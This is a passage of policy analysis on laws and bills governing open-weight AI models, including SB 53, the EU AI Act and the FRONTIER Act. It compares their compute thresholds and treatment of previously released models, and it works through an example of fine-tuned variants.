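MacCarthy thinks governments can still restrict an open model after its weights are public. He wants a ban on models that fail their safety tests, and rejects the argument that only criminals would keep them. He writes that governments ban guns and child pornography even though some criminals obtain both. People who wanted a banned model would have to find it without Hugging Face and run it without Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

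The comparison with guns has a weakness, because each criminal needs a separate gun while one copy of a model can supply everybody. Child pornography is a closer comparison, since it also spreads as files, and bans do make it harder to find. But banning it sacrifices no lawful use, whereas most people who downloaded GLM-5.3 probably wanted it for programming. MacCarthy also overstates how much people depend on large cloud companies, since a small firm or a criminal group can buy or rent a server for GLM-5.3 elsewhere.

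A ban would do the most good if it came within days of release, applied to a model too large for most private machines, and left no equally dangerous model available. In December 2026, banning GLM-5.3 alone would achieve very little, because anyone looking for a hacking tool could use K3.1 Pro. Banning both would achieve more, but it would also burden lawful users much more.

AI Frontiers takes the opposite view and favours open release by default. In August 2025 its commentary argued that the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". That claim is now out of date for hacking, though the general argument is not. The commentary is also more open to regulation than its tone suggests. It suggests that governments could, if necessary, require leading developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and record their reasons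 for publishing.

Amodei wants something very similar. The remaining disagreement is about who decides after a bad result. AI Frontiers would leave the decision to the developer, who must explain it, unless the evidence is strong enough for the state to intervene. But having to explain the decision may not be enough to stop a developer whose rival has just published a similar model.

### What the laws and bills cover

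Most laws now in force do not determine which models developers may release. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws on leading models. These laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in America and abroad.

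California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers both their existing and new models. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The law makes no exception for open weights, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing them.

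The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on openness. It exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires large companies to obtain a separate commercial agreement, and European Commission guidelines exclude such licences. The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computing in this category.

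The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act did not ban models already on the market, but gave their developers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights much like any other release. It also lists releasing weights as a change to a model that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that decided to release the weights of an old closed model could therefore face new duties, if it had trained the model with enough computing power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers in each higher tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below.

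One clause in the bill makes it harder for developers to excuse their models by pointing to others. The bill excludes information that people can already find, but only if they can find it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer couldn't argue that its model's advice on viruses was harmless because Kimi K3 gives the same advice. The clause covers only information, so it is less clear how it would apply to a model that carries out an attack itself.

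The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The South Korean bank breaches would have fallen far below this threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, did not require the harm to come from one incident. The single-incident requirement matters for open models because thousands of unconnected people can download the same model and each do a little damage with it.

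Other bills would let the government stop a release. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, introduced one in 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in a federal evaluation programme, and releasing an open-source system would count as deployment. The penalty would be $1 million a day.

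Two stronger proposals followed in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government would also have emergency power to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would work on closed models but not on downloaded copies of open ones.

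The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason magazine objected in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban on traits applies regardless of a model's release date, so it can cover any model already in use that has those traits. Supporters could exempt existing models, but that would permit traits they consider dangerous. They could also choose traits that no current model has, which would leave today's users unaffected but give regulators less warning. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

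| Law or bill | What triggers it | Open weights | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | General-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Fewer documents required, unless the model has systemic risk | Developers have until August 2027 if the model was on sale before August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, in force | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same rules as closed models | Safety frameworks cover them; new reports only after substantial changes |
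| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties with higher revenue and spending | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Safety frameworks cover all of a large developer's frontier models |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | Release of an advanced model | No exemption in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Not discussed in that comparison |
| SAFE AI Act, proposed | Internal or external use of a frontier model | No exemption in the sponsors' announcement | Emergency power to stop dangerous models |
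| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | A ban on traits could apply to open and closed models alike | Could be illegal if they have the traits, as Reason objects |

Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, the best models could by then complete tasks nearly ten times as long as today's best models can, and an exemption for existing models would cover any of them that had already been published. Developers would also have a reason to hurry their releases. Congress could avoid this by choosing an earlier cut-off date for the exemption, such as the day a bill was introduced, or by exempting only models no more capable than a specified current model.

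### A model released before the rule and altered after it

Suppose a company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it in March 2027. In July, a law takes effect that covers new models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In October, the company, a rival and a start-up each publish an improved version of the model. The start-up has trained its version only on hacking.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with any later training that a developer adds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes over the original developer's duties only if it adds more than a third of the computing used in the original training, which here means more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The costs below assume H100 GPUs at $2 an hour, working at 40% of their top speed.

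| Who alters the model | Operations added | Cost | Total | Above 10²⁶? | More than a third added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | 2 × 10²⁵ | $28 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Not needed; it is already responsible |
| Rival | 4 × 10²⁵ | $56 million | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | 10²³ | $140,000 | 9.01 × 10²⁵ | No | No |

Neither rule covers the start-up, although its version may be the most dangerous of the three. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would probably not have covered it either. The bill would have made someone who fine-tuned a model responsible for it only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Legislators set such limits high to protect hobbyists and small firms, most of whom fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

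A rule based on ability could cover the start-up's version if altered models counted as new ones. Suppose the limit was 75% on a set of hacking tasks, and the original model solved 60% of them and the new version 80%. The start-up would then have to keep the new version's weights private. But anyone else with the original model and $140,000 could repeat the training in secret. In practice, the exemption for the March model therefore also covers whatever people can cheaply make from it. Before exempting a model, legislators would need to know both how it scored at release and how dangerous it becomes after that kind of fine-tuning.

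Greenblatt thinks people who build on an open model should not train it on dangerous virology data if they intend to publish the result. A law could turn this into a duty to test any published version trained on any of a short list of dangerous subjects, however few operations the training took. If the list included hacking, the duty would apply to the start-up, but also to many security companies that train models to find and repair flaws. Those companies would have to pay for tests or keep their improved models to themselves.
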